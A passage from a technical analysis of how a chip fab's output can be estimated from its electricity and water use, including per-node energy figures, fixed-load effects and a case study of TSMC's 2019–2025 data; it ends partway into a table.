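The last column required some arithmetic. Nagapurkar and Das give a figure per photomask, and the range assumes 40 to 50 layers, which is plausible for a 20 nm logic chip. Gallagher and colleagues put emissions for a 3 nm wafer at 1,420 kg of CO₂ equivalent, 72% of them from electricity. At their grid average of 0.509 kg per kilowatt-hour, that implies about 2,000 kWh per wafer.

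The two estimates at 20 nm differ the most, with the higher 35% to 70% above the lower. They are also the only independent pair in the table, because Greenpeace's figures come from imec's 2020 research. The gap at 3 nm is therefore between an older and a newer imec model.

A labelling error may explain part of the 3 nm gap. In its 2020 article, imec reported that a 2 nm wafer takes 3.46 times as much electricity as a 28 nm wafer. In Greenpeace's figures, the row labelled 3 nm is 3.47 times the 28 nm figure, so that row may describe 2 nm. If the rows just above it are also mislabelled by one generation, the 5 nm figure would fall slightly, to 1,960 kWh, and the 3 nm figure would fall to 2,030 kWh, close to the newer estimate.

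Even with this correction, the newer imec figures are lower for the most advanced nodes. imec (2025) puts the footprint of a 2 nm wafer at about 1,600 kg of CO₂ equivalent, of which electricity can make up 60%. On the same average grid, that comes to about 1,900 kWh, compared with 2,310 kWh in the last row of the table, if that row is for 2 nm. Gallagher's November 2025 chart covers 28 nm to A14, and its scale ends at 2,000 kWh. imec seems to have revised its estimates down since 2020, though changes in the process it models could also explain the difference.

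Many other published models draw on imec too. *Architecture Carbon Tool v3* (Lee, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Meta with three models of logic chips, two of which use imec's data. *ECO-CHIP* (2023), an academic model, uses a range of 0.8 to 3.5 kWh per square centimetre, or about 570 to 2,470 kWh per wafer. Greenpeace's figures fall within that range, but this is weak confirmation if both come from the same source.

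TechInsights offers a better check because it modelled real fabs. Its model covers 167 fabs and 220 company-specific processes, though it too takes some of its tool data from imec's 2020 paper. Jones compared the modelled electricity use with company-wide data for GlobalFoundries and SK Hynix, TSMC's data for Taiwan, and data for four Intel sites. He describes the match as excellent everywhere except at Intel's Oregon site. He is assessing his own firm's product, but the consumption data he used for comparison did not come from the model.

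Emissions estimates differ by more. Gallagher and colleagues cite a review in which earlier estimates of chipmaking's climate impact differed by up to a factor of seven, partly because they covered different things and filled gaps differently. Tech Design Forum's *Sustainability work puts numbers on chipmaking production at IEDM* mentions estimates by the testing company Bureau Veritas that were up to double imec's for nodes from 28 nm to 10 nm. Emissions also depend on process gases and the power grid, so these differences don't translate directly into differences in electricity use.

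For a 3 nm fab that used 1,000 GWh in a year, the two figures in the table give about 430,000 and 500,000 wafers. For a 20 nm fab with the same consumption, the estimate ranges from about 730,000 to 1.2 million.

### Why newer nodes take more

A newer node packs the circuits more tightly, and the fab needs more steps to print them. One measure of this density is the metal pitch, the distance from one of the chip's finest wires to the next. Rolin gives a pitch of 90 nm at the 28 nm node, 64 nm at both 20 nm and 14 nm, 48 nm at 10 nm and 40 nm at 7 nm. Electricity per wafer follows a similar pattern in Greenpeace's figures, barely changing between 20 nm and 14 nm, where the pitch stayed the same, then rising by 29% at 10 nm.

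Before EUV, the best lithography machines used light with a wavelength of 193 nm. A single exposure with this light cannot print lines much closer together than about 80 nm, so fabs used multiple patterning. In the simplest version, the fab splits one dense pattern between two masks and prints them one after the other. In a more elaborate version, it prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, and the remaining film forms twice as many lines. Doing this twice produces four lines for every one printed. Each round adds deposition, etching and cleaning steps, which all use electricity.

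EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm and can print many of these patterns in one exposure. This removes steps, but the remaining exposure uses much more power. According to calculations in the 2020 imec article, an EUV machine had to process at least 110 wafers an hour to use no more electricity per wafer than quadruple patterning on the finest metal lines.

Later comparisons show a clearer electricity saving from EUV. TechInsights found that TSMC's EUV version of 7 nm used less electricity than its earlier version without EUV, and in 2025 imec reached the same conclusion for its own 7 nm process. Faster scanners probably explain much of the change since 2020.

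Newer nodes still take more electricity overall because they also add layers, especially for wiring. At pitches below about 30 nm, even EUV may need more than one exposure per layer. Rolin describes savings from fewer steps being outweighed by higher electricity use for lithography, so the total keeps rising.

Older academic work found a smaller rise. Nagapurkar and Das describe a tool called GreenChip, whose developers concluded that manufacturing energy nearly doubled between the 130 nm and 7 nm nodes. In Greenpeace's figures, it more than doubles between 28 nm and 7 nm alone. Scaling up a 28 nm figure with the GreenChip trend would therefore underestimate the electricity per wafer at 7 nm and overestimate the number of wafers.

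### How much power an EUV scanner draws

An EUV lithography machine, or scanner, draws up to 1,170 kW, according to TechInsights figures in Tom's Hardware's *Analyst firm raises alarm about EUV chipmaking tools*. An EUV machine uses about ten times as much power as an older 193 nm machine, by imec's rule of thumb, so the 193 nm machine would draw around 120 kW.

Most of the power goes into making EUV light. A laser fires at droplets of tin, turning them into a hot plasma that emits the light. According to TechInsights' *Breaking Down the Environment 'Budgets' of Chipmaking*, tens of kilowatts of laser power yield only a few hundred watts of usable light, and less than 2% of the initial energy reaches the wafer. EUV does not pass through glass lenses, so the machine uses mirrors, which absorb much of the light.

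At 1,170 kW and 110 wafers an hour, the scanner uses 10.6 kWh per exposure. Twenty exposures would take 213 kWh, about a tenth of the electricity for a 2,000 kWh wafer. If the scanner handled 160 wafers an hour at the same power, the twenty exposures would take 146 kWh. A 193 nm machine at 120 kW, which can process more than 200 wafers an hour, uses around half a kilowatt-hour per exposure. Most of the electricity used in multiple patterning therefore goes to the extra deposition, etching and cleaning.

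TechInsights estimates that EUV equipment uses about 11% of a fab's electricity. It projects the same share for 2030, when it expects 59 fabs with EUV scanners to use 54,000 GWh a year, including 6,100 GWh for the scanners. Tom's Hardware reports these totals in gigawatts, but they only make sense in gigawatt-hours. The 11% is an average over whole fabs, some of which also make chips that need few or no EUV exposures. Gallagher and colleagues find that the scanner dominates energy use among the process areas at 3 nm.

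The next generation of EUV machines, known as High-NA, uses larger optics to print finer lines and draws up to 1,400 kW, about 20% more than current machines. In the TechInsights model, High-NA still reduces the total electricity used per wafer at the 14A node, because one High-NA exposure replaces several on current machines.

Fabs can also get more wafers out of their existing scanners by lowering the dose, which is the amount of light a resist needs. The dose largely determines how long each exposure takes. In its 2025 article, imec reports an 18% lower dose for a pattern with a 28 nm pitch. The electricity saving would be less than 18%, because the machine also spends time loading and positioning wafers.

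A 5 nm fab in 2020 probably had slower scanners than the same fab in 2025 and used more electricity for each exposure. Dividing its 2020 electricity use by a 2025 per-wafer figure would therefore overstate how many wafers it made.

### Why fabs at the same node differ

Weather affects how much electricity a fab needs to treat incoming air. In hot weather, as Jones explains, the fab cools the air below room temperature to remove moisture and then reheats it. In cold weather it warms and humidifies the air. A fab in Taiwan's humid climate will usually need more cooling than one in Oregon, and a fab's electricity use may rise in summer even if production doesn't. Some sites also burn natural gas for heating, and a few generate their own electricity with it, which lowers the reading on the grid meter.

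Two companies may also use different processes at what they both call 7 nm. TSMC has made 7 nm chips with and without EUV. Chinese fabs cannot buy EUV machines because of export controls, so they depend on multiple patterning. Based on the TechInsights comparison, they would use more electricity for a similar wafer. An analyst who applied an EUV fab's figure to a Chinese fab would therefore overestimate its output. A chip with more layers of wiring also takes more steps, even at the same node in the same fab.

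A fab also tends to become more efficient as a node matures. TSMC aims to double energy efficiency within five years of starting mass production at each node. According to Chao, efficiency at 5 nm had improved by only 0.6 times by the fifth year, 2024. If that means 60% more output per kilowatt-hour, a unit of output in 2024 took nearly 40% less electricity than at the start. That reduction is larger than the gap between the two estimates at 3 nm. Some of the improvement may come from running the fab fuller, which spreads its fixed electricity use over more wafers.

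Individual efficiency measures save little electricity per wafer. In Gallagher's example, a new cleaning recipe could save about 6 million kWh a year in a 28 nm fab making a million wafers, or 6 kWh per wafer. That is less than 1% of the 670 kWh in the table. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, estimates that a technique for avoiding some EUV double patterning saves about 15 kWh per wafer, according to Tech Design Forum. A fab would need dozens of such changes to shift the estimate noticeably.

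Research wafers can distort the figure further, because engineers run them through the tools to test recipes for a new process, which uses electricity but yields no products. This is probably why TechInsights underestimated the electricity use of Intel's Oregon site, which develops new processes. Jones later received data suggesting more activity there than he had assumed. Research wafers likely use a smaller share of the electricity at an ordinary production fab, but that share may be substantial in the months before a new node enters mass production.

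### Why companies seldom publish figures by node

Companies treat the data behind these figures as trade secrets. Nagapurkar and Das note that perhaps only manufacturers such as Intel, Micron and TSMC have data on the energy used in each manufacturing step. A figure for a whole node would reveal less, but a competitor could still use it to judge how many steps a process has or how well the machines run.

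A figure for each node can also be hard to work out, because a site may run several nodes in connected buildings with shared chillers and water plants. The company would have to divide that shared load among the nodes, and different methods would give different answers. TSMC avoids this by publishing a company-wide average for electricity per mask layer. Chao wants TSMC to set indicators for each node, including kilowatt-hours per mask layer.

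Customers have some reason to press for the same thing, since many now report the emissions from making their products, but their reports are usually too broad to help. Lee and colleagues note that Nvidia's assessment of its HGX H100 server gives only total emissions, so they have to enter it in their model as a single number.

A whole fab's electricity use can be converted to a per-wafer figure only if the number of wafers is known. TechInsights' *A Look Ahead to the Sustainability of 2nm Processes* estimates that a 2 nm fab in Oregon would use more than 400 GWh a year, but its public summary does not include the number of wafers the fab would make. At 2,000 kWh each, 400 GWh would cover about 200,000 wafers a year, or 17,000 a month. If the fab were designed for 25,000 a month, the same total would imply about 1,330 kWh per wafer.

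For now, the best test of a model is to compare its results with the reported consumption of companies and sites whose output is roughly known. Such tests somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because errors at different fabs can cancel out. When Jones compared modelled emissions with official data for four US sites, the combined total matched better than the individual sites did. Errors would not cancel out in this way for an analyst estimating the past output of a single fab.

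## Electricity use when a fab runs below capacity

A fab that halves its output uses much more than half the electricity it used before, because most of its equipment has to stay on. In 2023, TSMC shipped 21% fewer wafers than in 2022 but used 10% more electricity, so an analyst with only the power figures would have concluded that output had risen.

### What stays on when few wafers come through

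Clean-room fans have to keep the air moving at the same speed however many wafers are in the room. TSMC's *2024 Sustainability Report* gives the minimum speed as 0.45 metres per second for each 120 cm square fan unit. That year TSMC fitted a more efficient fan in the first phases of two new sites, Fab 20 and Fab 22. It cut each unit's power by 0.018 kW and saved 3.3 million kWh, the amount about 21,000 units would save in a full year. TSMC puts the average saving at 6.1%, so the old design would have used about 54 million kWh a year in those two buildings. A year later TSMC still described both sites as newly established, so the fans probably did much of this running before the sites had sold many wafers.

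Exhaust treatment also runs around the clock. Electrically heated scrubbers destroy the waste gases at 700 to 1,000 °C. TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report* explains that backup scrubbers had to stay hot too, so they could take over at once if the main unit failed. TSMC has now given the backups a sleep mode, which saves 85 million kWh a year across 2,444 units, or about 4 kW of continuous power per idle unit.

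Process tools draw power while they wait for wafers, partly because their vacuum pumps keep running. Chillers also use power to remove the heat that the idle tools give off. In 2025 TSMC was still studying whether it could develop energy-saving modes for its tools on standby, which suggests that many of its tools lack such a mode.

Some electrical loads fall with output. The plasma in deposition and etching tools needs power mainly while a wafer is inside, and a fab that rinses fewer wafers uses less electricity to purify water.

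TSMC does not publish how much of its electricity use is fixed and how much varies with output. If the support systems, which take about half of a fab's electricity, draw the same power at any output, and an idle tool draws half as much power as a working one, then 75% of the electricity used at full output is fixed. Both assumptions are crude, since the support systems' use varies a little with output and idle power differs between tools. TSMC's company-wide totals, discussed below, also suggest a high fixed share.

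### How the fixed load magnifies errors

For a fab whose equipment doesn't change during the year, the earlier formula for wafers can be written as

N = (E − F) ÷ v, or E = F + vN

where E is the year's electricity, F the fixed load, v the variable electricity per wafer and N the number of wafers.

Let s be the variable share of the load, which is vN ÷ E. Subtracting the fixed load magnifies a percentage error in E by 1 ÷ s:

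% error in N = % error in E ÷ s

Suppose a fab uses 1,000 GWh in a year, of which 700 GWh is fixed, and each wafer adds 600 kWh. The variable part is 300 GWh, so the fab processed 500,000 wafers and s, the variable share of electricity use, is 30%. If the analyst's electricity figure is 5% too high, the variable part appears to be 350 GWh and the estimate rises to 583,000 wafers, 17% too high.

An error in the fixed load works in the opposite direction:

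% error in N = −(% error in F) × (1 − s) ÷ s

A fixed load set 5% too high, at 735 GWh, leaves 265 GWh for wafers. The estimate then falls to 442,000 wafers, 12% too low. A 5% error in v matters less, changing the estimate by only about 5%.

| Variable share s | Error in wafers from a 5% error in E | Error in wafers from a 5% error in F |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 17% | 12% |
| 20% | 25% | 20% |
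| 10% | 50% | 45% |

Errors in E and F sometimes cancel. Suppose the meter also covers offices that use a steady 10 GWh a year. If the analyst worked out F from the same meter while the fab was producing nothing, E and F both include the offices' electricity, and subtracting F from E removes it. If F comes from a model of the fab alone, the estimate is 17,000 wafers too high.

The variable share, s, also shrinks as a fab's output falls. At half output, the fab in the example would use 850 GWh, of which only 150 GWh is variable. That makes s about 18%, so a 5% error in the electricity figure becomes a 28% error in the wafer estimate. The method is therefore least accurate for years when a fab ran far below capacity.

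A bigger problem is that a large fab with little work can use as much electricity as a smaller one running at full capacity. If the example fab had 18% more capacity and proportionally larger electrical loads, and ran at half capacity, it would also use 1,000 GWh but would process 294,000 wafers instead of 500,000. An analyst who doesn't know the fab's capacity can't use the annual electricity total to tell the two cases apart.

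### TSMC's electricity and output from 2019 to 2025

TSMC publishes enough data to test the method on a whole company. The table shows the implied number of mask layers TSMC processed each year, calculated by dividing its total electricity use, renewable and non-renewable, by its reported kWh per layer.

| Year | Electricity, GWh | kWh per mask layer | Implied mask layers, million | Wafers shipped, million | Revenue share of 7 nm and newer |
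|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 14,300, including gas | not comparable | | | 27% |
| 2020 | 16,060 | 26.7 | 601 | | 41% |
| 2021 | 18,080 | 25.9 | 698 | | 50% |
| 2022 | 21,080 | 27.7 | 761 | 15.25 | 53% |
| 2023 | 23,220 | 40.5 | 573 | 12.00 | 58% |
| 2024 | 25,550 | 37.1 | 689 | | 69% |
| 2025 | 28,770 | 34.7 | 829 | about 15 | 74% |

The table shows shipments only for the years compared below. The 2019 row is less reliable than the others. According to Tracenable, a data site, TSMC's total energy use rose 73% between 2019 and 2023, which implies about 14,300 GWh for 2019, including natural gas. TSMC began reporting its per-unit figures in 12-inch equivalents in 2020, so a per-layer figure from 2019 would not be directly comparable with later ones. The electricity totals include TSMC's research centre as well as production.

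TSMC's capacity and output were each 15 to 16 million wafers in 2022, according to the *Operational Highlights* chapter of its annual report for 2023. In 2023 capacity rose to 16 to 17 million while output fell to 11 to 12 million. Dividing shipments by the midpoint of the capacity range gives a utilisation close to 100% in 2022 and about 73% in 2023.

The implied layers fell by 25% in 2023, a little more than shipments did. They work out to about 50 layers per wafer in 2022 and 48 in 2023, both plausible for a company that makes old and new nodes. The layer and shipment figures come from separate reports, so their agreement makes it unlikely that shipments fell only because TSMC held back finished wafers.

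Patel and Wong (2023), in *TSMC's Heroic Assumption*, put TSMC's shipments at nearly 4 million wafers a quarter before the downturn, 3.7 million in the last quarter of 2022 and 3.2 million in the first quarter of 2023. Their utilisation figures are based on unpublished data from SemiAnalysis, the chip industry research firm they write for. They estimate that TSMC's 7 nm lines ran at about 83% of capacity at the end of 2022, below 70% in the first quarter of 2023 and below 60% in the second. Its 16 nm lines fell to about 75%, while its 5 nm lines ran at around 88%.

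### Whether 3 nm or idle capacity raised the figure

TSMC's electricity use per mask layer rose 46% in 2023, from 27.7 to 40.5 kWh. According to Data Center Dynamics, the credit rating agency S&P Global linked the increase to 3 nm production, which was scaling up that year. *TSMC's Growing Electricity Demand Could Stress Credit In 2030 Warns S&P* (Zafar) adds that nodes older than 7 nm fell from 47% of TSMC's sales in 2022 to 42% in 2023.

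Both articles get units wrong. Zafar gives TSMC's 2023 consumption as 232 GW, but TSMC's charts use units of 100 GWh, so the correct figure is 23,200 GWh. The article also at one point gives the 40.5 kWh as the electricity for a whole wafer, but it is for one mask layer. An analyst who used it as the per-wafer figure would be wrong by a factor of about fifty.

TSMC's other figures don't fit S&P's explanation well, although it is plausible because 3 nm needs many EUV exposures. Between 2020 and 2021, the share of revenue from 7 nm and newer nodes rose by nine percentage points, while electricity per layer fell slightly. In 2023 the share rose by only five points. It rose another sixteen points by 2025, while electricity per layer fell from 40.5 to 34.7 kWh.

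There was also too little 3 nm production in 2023 to account for the jump. Patel and Wong report that TSMC expected 3 nm to bring in a mid-single-digit percentage of its revenue that year. Since 3 nm wafers sell for more than the average wafer, 5% of revenue would mean fewer than 600,000 wafers. At 2,310 kWh each, the higher of the two 3 nm estimates in the last section, they would have used less than 1,400 GWh. If TSMC had still needed 27.7 kWh per layer, it would have used about 15,900 GWh in 2023, 7,300 GWh less than it did. All the electricity used by the 3 nm wafers would cover only about a fifth of that gap.

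TSMC's 8-inch fabs are too old for EUV or 3 nm, yet the average carbon footprint of their wafers also rose, from 345 kg of CO₂ equivalent in 2020 to 431 kg in 2023. TSMC attributes the higher footprints at its mature nodes mainly to low utilisation in 2023, but also to counting more raw materials, so idle capacity can't account for the whole 25% increase.

TSMC's 5 nm node is better for comparison because the technology stayed much the same. TSMC publishes an index of the mask layers it makes per kilowatt-hour at 5 nm, starting at 1.0 in 2020. The index reached 1.6 in 2022, fell to 1.0 in 2023, and rose to 1.6 in 2024 and 1.8 in 2025. A 5 nm layer therefore took about 60% more electricity in 2023 than in 2022.

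Lower utilisation alone can't explain so large a change. If 5 nm lines ran at 88% and their whole load were fixed, electricity per layer would rise by only 14%. Utilisation may have dropped further later in the year, or TSMC may have counted electricity for lines it was still installing or converting. It has converted lines before, from 10 nm to 7 nm, and lines under conversion use power but produce nothing.

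Lower utilisation also cannot explain all of the 46% rise in electricity per layer that TSMC reported company-wide. Utilisation fell from nearly 100% to 73%, which would raise electricity per layer by about 38% even if the whole load were fixed. If 70% of the load at full output is fixed, lower utilisation explains an increase of about 26%, and the other causes need to add about 16% on top of that. If only half the load is fixed, they need to add about 23%.

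S&P was probably partly right. TSMC had to power its 3 nm lines before they shipped many wafers, and its electricity use per layer in 2025 was still 25% above the 2022 level, even though it processed more layers than in 2022. Some of the improvement since 2023 also came from 3 nm, where output per kilowatt-hour rose by half between 2024 and 2025. But idle capacity looks like the larger cause of the jump in 2023. On its earnings call for the last quarter of 2023, TSMC named lower utilisation and the 3 nm ramp as the main reasons its profit margin fell that year, according to Statementdog's transcript, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2023 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

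The 2023 data also give a rough estimate of the fixed share, assuming that TSMC's full-load electricity use that year was its 2022 use plus 2,310 kWh for each wafer of added capacity. If TSMC added 1 million wafers of capacity, its actual use was 99% of the full-load figure at 73% utilisation, which would make 97% of the load fixed. If it added 1.75 million, about the most that its published ranges allow, the fixed share is 74%. Both results are probably too high, because TSMC's electricity use also grew for reasons largely unrelated to current production, such as fitting out new sites. A fixed share of around 70%, and so an s of around 30%, seems reasonable for the company as a whole.

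### How wrong an estimate for 2023 would have been

At the start of 2024, an analyst could have known TSMC's electricity use for 2022 and 2023 and its output for 2022. The obvious way to estimate 2023 output is to divide that year's electricity use by the 2022 average of 1,380 kWh per wafer. A more careful analyst might count the 3 nm wafers separately or subtract the fixed load first. The table compares the results with the 12.0 million wafers that TSMC shipped in 2023.

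| Method | Estimated wafers in 2023, million | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 average per wafer | 16.8 | 40% too high |
| Same, with 600,000 wafers at 3 nm counted separately | 16.4 | 37% too high |
| 2022 fixed load subtracted, s = 50% | 18.4 | 53% too high |
| 2022 fixed load subtracted, s = 30% | 20.4 | 70% too high |

Subtracting the fixed load made the estimate worse because the analyst used the 2022 figure, and TSMC had since added equipment. The formula attributes all of the extra electricity to extra wafers, and its last result exceeds TSMC's capacity of 16 to 17 million wafers.

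Updating the fixed load for the new equipment would have improved the estimate, but not enough to make it reliable. If 30% of full-capacity electricity use varies with output (s = 30%), a fall in utilisation from 100% to 73% cuts electricity use by about 8%. The uncertainty about how much power the new lines needed is at least that large, so the drop in output can't be picked out from an annual electricity total.

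The analyst might also have found a source that seemed to confirm the wrong estimate of 16.8 million wafers. TSMC's *Sustainability Accounting Standards Board Index*, which lists the company's data under a common reporting standard, gives "total production" as about 15, 16 and 17 million wafers for 2022, 2023 and 2024. The estimate would have looked only 5% too high compared with the 2023 figure. But that figure matches TSMC's capacity that year, and TSMC's annual report puts output at 11 to 12 million.

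Calibrating on other years would also have been misleading. From 2023 to 2025, TSMC's shipments rose by about 25% and its electricity use by 24%. These percentages matched by coincidence, as TSMC was filling idle capacity and building more at the same time, so they don't show that electricity use closely follows output.

### The ceiling on wafers

The simplest method of estimating wafers from electricity use gives 16.8 million for 2023, which is within TSMC's own range of 16 to 17 million for its capacity that year. The method estimates capacity because TSMC ran nearly full in 2022, so the average electricity use per wafer that year is roughly what each wafer of capacity needs.

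An analyst can use this to set a ceiling on output. The average electricity per wafer is F ÷ N + v, which falls as N rises and is lowest when the fab is full. Dividing a year's electricity by the full-load average therefore gives the most wafers the fab could have made:

N ≤ E ÷ (electricity per wafer at full output)

The example fab averages 2,000 kWh per wafer at full load. If it uses 850 GWh, dividing by that average gives a ceiling of 425,000 wafers, although it would have processed only 250,000. The cruder upper bound given earlier, which assumes no fixed load, would be 1.4 million.

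The ceiling is safe only if the full-load figure for electricity per wafer is low enough. New nodes tend to raise electricity use per wafer, so an old average usually gives a ceiling that is too high, which is the safer error. Applying the 2022 average to TSMC's electricity use in 2024 gives 18.5 million wafers, about 9% above the 17 million in the company's index. Efficiency gains lower electricity use per wafer, so an old figure can also make the ceiling too low. TSMC's energy-saving measures in 2025 saved about 900 GWh, or 3% of its electricity use, and its 5 nm lines made 1.8 times as many layers per kilowatt-hour that year as in their first year. A ceiling based on first-year figures would have been well below what those lines could make.

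A ceiling on wafers can also be too low if a fab switches to simpler chips with fewer layers, because it could then process more wafers with the same electricity. Counting mask layers avoids most of this problem. TSMC's lowest electricity use per layer was 25.9 kWh, in 2021. At that rate, its electricity in 2023 would have covered 897 million layers, 56% more than it processed. From 2020 to 2025, the ceiling is about 5.1 billion layers, only 23% above the implied total of about 4.2 billion, because the years when TSMC's fabs were full partly make up for the year when they weren't. This helps in estimating a stock of chips, where the total over several years matters more than any single year.

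The ceiling covers only capacity that is switched on. If a company completely shut down part of a fab during a slump, its electricity use and the ceiling would both fall. The ceiling would still be valid, because equipment without power makes no wafers. Electricity used by a line still being installed or tested raises the ceiling.

A fab's electricity use puts an upper limit on its production but can't show that the fab reached it. If a government declares that a plant made 200,000 wafers and the plant used enough electricity to make 450,000, the declaration could be true. A declaration of 600,000 would be harder to believe. The limit is most useful for finding hidden chips when it is low, because low electricity use rules out large production.

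### What monthly and hourly data could add

Monthly data make it easier to separate the fixed and variable loads, because a fab's equipment changes less in a few months than in a year. If an analyst knows the output for several months, plotting electricity against wafers gives a roughly straight line. Its slope is v, and its value at zero output is F. The analyst can then use the line to estimate output in months when it is unknown, until the fab adds equipment.

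Changes in production may cause only small changes in a fab's electricity use. TSMC's shipments fell by about 14% between the last quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2023. If 30% of electricity use varies with output (s = 30%), that would lower electricity use by about 4%, and the difference in cooling between a hot month and a mild one could hide it. Comparing the same month in different years removes some of the weather effect, but the fab may have added equipment in between. The analyst also has to match each month's electricity use to wafers that the fab finished up to several months later.

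A fab runs at about the same rate all day, so most of the difference in its electricity use between afternoon and night comes from changes in the outside air. With hourly data, an analyst could measure how electricity use responds to temperature and humidity within a day and remove that effect before comparing months.

Hourly data can also show when equipment changed. A new group of tools may raise the load by several megawatts within days or weeks and keep it there, whereas busier use of existing tools would usually raise it more gradually. With these dates, an analyst would have known that much of TSMC's extra electricity use in 2023 came from new lines, and when to stop using the old figure for fixed load.

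Interruptions in production give the most direct estimate of the fixed load, F. If a fab stops processing wafers for maintenance but keeps its clean room and tools ready, its load during those hours is close to F. A power cut or an earthquake is less useful because the fab may lose some of its support systems, and restarting the tools takes extra electricity.

Electricity data at 15-minute intervals exist for at least some fabs. In 2025 TSMC took part in a Taiwanese pilot scheme that matches its renewable supply to each fab's demand every 15 minutes. Outsiders would find these readings harder to obtain than the annual totals TSMC publishes. An analyst who had them would still need some months of known output to convert a change in megawatts into a number of wafers.

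## Water use as a second measure

Water use, like electricity use, has a large fixed part. In 2023, TSMC's wafer shipments fell by 21%, but its tap water use fell by only 3%. Fabs also clean and reuse most of their water, so a fab that recycles more can buy less without making fewer wafers.

### Where the water goes

A fab makes ultrapure water by forcing city water through fine membranes and then removing the remaining impurities in several further stages. The membranes leave behind a stream of salty water, so a purification plant commonly needs around 1.5 litres of city water for each litre of ultrapure water. The fab can use some of this salty water where purity doesn't matter.

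Most of the ultrapure water goes to machines that etch, clean and rinse wafers in liquid. In TSMC's 2021 review of its advanced process tools, these wet tools accounted for more than 70% of the water used.

TSMC sorts its wastewater into 39 streams by what is in it. A fab can purify the cleaner rinse water again. Dirtier water can go to the scrubbers, which wash chemicals out of exhaust air, or to the cooling towers. The fab treats the rest and sends it to a sewage plant, which for TSMC's Taiwanese sites usually belongs to the science park.

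Cooling towers remove the fab's heat by evaporating water, so much of the water they use never reaches the sewer. Fabs also use water that the city meter doesn't measure. They collect rain and the moisture that condenses on their air-conditioning coils, and some buy reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater from an outside plant.

### Litres per wafer and per mask layer

TSMC publishes its water use per mask layer, and the annual totals used to calculate it, in its sustainability reports. The table combines these figures with total water use, including reclaimed water, from TSMC's annual report for 2024.

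| Year | Tap water, million m³ | Reclaimed water, million m³ | Wastewater, million m³ | Process water reused | Tap water per mask layer, litres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 82.8 | | 55.1 | 85.4% | 119.9 |
| 2022 | 104.6 | | 70.9 | 85.7% | 137.3 |
| 2023 | 101.0 | 13 | 76.0 | 90.3% | 176.4 |
| 2024 | 109.2 | 20 | 86.0 | 88.1% | 161.0 |
| 2025 | 127.1 | 23 | 97.7 | 86.2% | 153.3 |

TSMC began using reclaimed water during 2022, but its totals do not show how much it used that year. Dividing tap water by litres per layer gives 573 million layers for 2023, the same as the electricity figures give. TSMC presumably divides both totals by the same layer count to get its per-layer figures, so the match does not confirm the estimate.

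TSMC used 6.9 cubic metres of tap water per wafer shipped in 2022 and 8.4 in 2023. Its 2024 target was 12.13 litres per square centimetre of wafer, or 8.6 cubic metres per 300 mm wafer, according to the Alliance for Water Stewardship's *Certification Report* (2025) on two TSMC fabs in Hsinchu. At the 2025 average, an 80-layer wafer would take about 12 cubic metres.

Packaging plants use much less water per wafer than fabs. The Alliance for Water Stewardship's *Certification Report* (2025) on a TSMC packaging plant in Taoyuan gives 2.37 litres, apparently also per square centimetre, or about 1.7 cubic metres per wafer. An analyst who applied a fab's figure to a site that also does packaging would therefore misjudge how many wafers it processed.

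New fabs distort the average more. TSMC estimates that fabs still qualifying their processes used about 20% of its tap water in 2025, and that without them the average would have been 122.3 litres per layer instead of 153.3. That drop is also about 20%, so these fabs must have produced very few of the year's layers.

### How reuse changes the estimate

The water balance of a fab is

supply = rinse demand × (1 − reuse rate) + evaporation + other uses

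Rinse demand is the ultrapure water that the wafers need, and the reuse rate is the share of it that the fab recovers. The analyst can rearrange the balance to estimate wafers:

wafers = (supply − evaporation − other uses) ÷ (rinse water per wafer × (1 − reuse rate))

The hypothetical fab from the last section processes 500,000 wafers a year and uses 1,000 GWh. If each wafer needs 10 cubic metres of rinse water, rinsing takes 5 million cubic metres a year. Cooling evaporates another 1.5 million, and other uses take 0.5 million. If the fab reuses 80% of its rinse water, it needs 1 million cubic metres of fresh water for rinsing and 3 million altogether. At 90% reuse, it needs 0.5 million for the same rinsing.

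The next table shows the estimates of an analyst who knows everything about this fab except that its reuse rate is no longer 80%.

| Actual reuse rate | Fresh water for rinsing, million m³ | Total supply, million m³ | Estimated wafers, assuming 80% reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 750,000 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 500,000 |
| 85% | 0.75 | 2.75 | 375,000 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 250,000 |

The fab makes 500,000 wafers in every row. Raising reuse to 90% cuts total supply by only a sixth, but the analyst concludes that output has halved.

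Small errors in the reuse rate matter more as fabs recycle more. At 80% reuse, a change of one percentage point alters the fresh water needed for rinsing by 5%, and at 90% by 10%. The analyst also needs to know whether a published rate covers process water or the whole plant. For the Hsinchu fabs, the Alliance for Water Stewardship records a 2024 target of 70–85% for process water and a separate target of 77% for the whole plant.

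Published reuse rates can be hard to interpret even when the definition seems clear. TSMC's process reuse rate rose from 85.7% to 90.3% in 2023, which should have cut the fresh water needed for the same rinsing by about a third. But TSMC's recycled water rose by a third, from 216 to 286 million cubic metres, while it processed 25% fewer layers. Dividing those volumes by the reuse rates implies that process water per layer rose by 68%. Rinsing recipes are unlikely to have changed that much in a year. Idle tools and newly installed lines may have used much of the extra water, or TSMC may have started counting more of its water as recycled.

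### How weather changes the cooling share

Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.68 kWh of heat, so each kilowatt-hour of waste heat can evaporate up to 1.5 litres. If all of the example fab's 1,000 GWh became heat and was removed by evaporation, the towers would need about 1.5 million cubic metres of water, the figure used above.

TSMC's data fit this calculation. In 2021 it took in 27.7 million cubic metres more tap water than it discharged as wastewater, or 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour it used. With reclaimed water included, the gap was 1.6 litres per kilowatt-hour in 2023 and 1.8 in 2025. Evaporation probably accounts for most of the gap, although some of the water left in other ways, such as in liquid waste, and chillers also have to remove heat from the outside air.

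In hot, humid weather the chillers work harder and the towers evaporate more water. In cold weather, more of the heat leaves by warming the air, which uses no water. If evaporation at the example fab were 20% above average in a summer month and 20% below in a winter month, the fab's supply would be 275,000 cubic metres in the summer month and 225,000 in the winter month, with no change in production. An analyst who subtracted the average evaporation from both readings would overestimate output by 30% in summer and underestimate it by 30% in winter.

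Recovered condensate partly offsets this effect, because humid air leaves more water on the coils when the towers need more. The
size of the offset depends on the site. In 2025 TSMC recovered an additional 279,000 cubic metres from its air-handling units, which is small compared with its tap water use.

### Which reading is closest to the wafers

| Reading | What changes it besides wafers processed | Who has it |
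|---|---|---|
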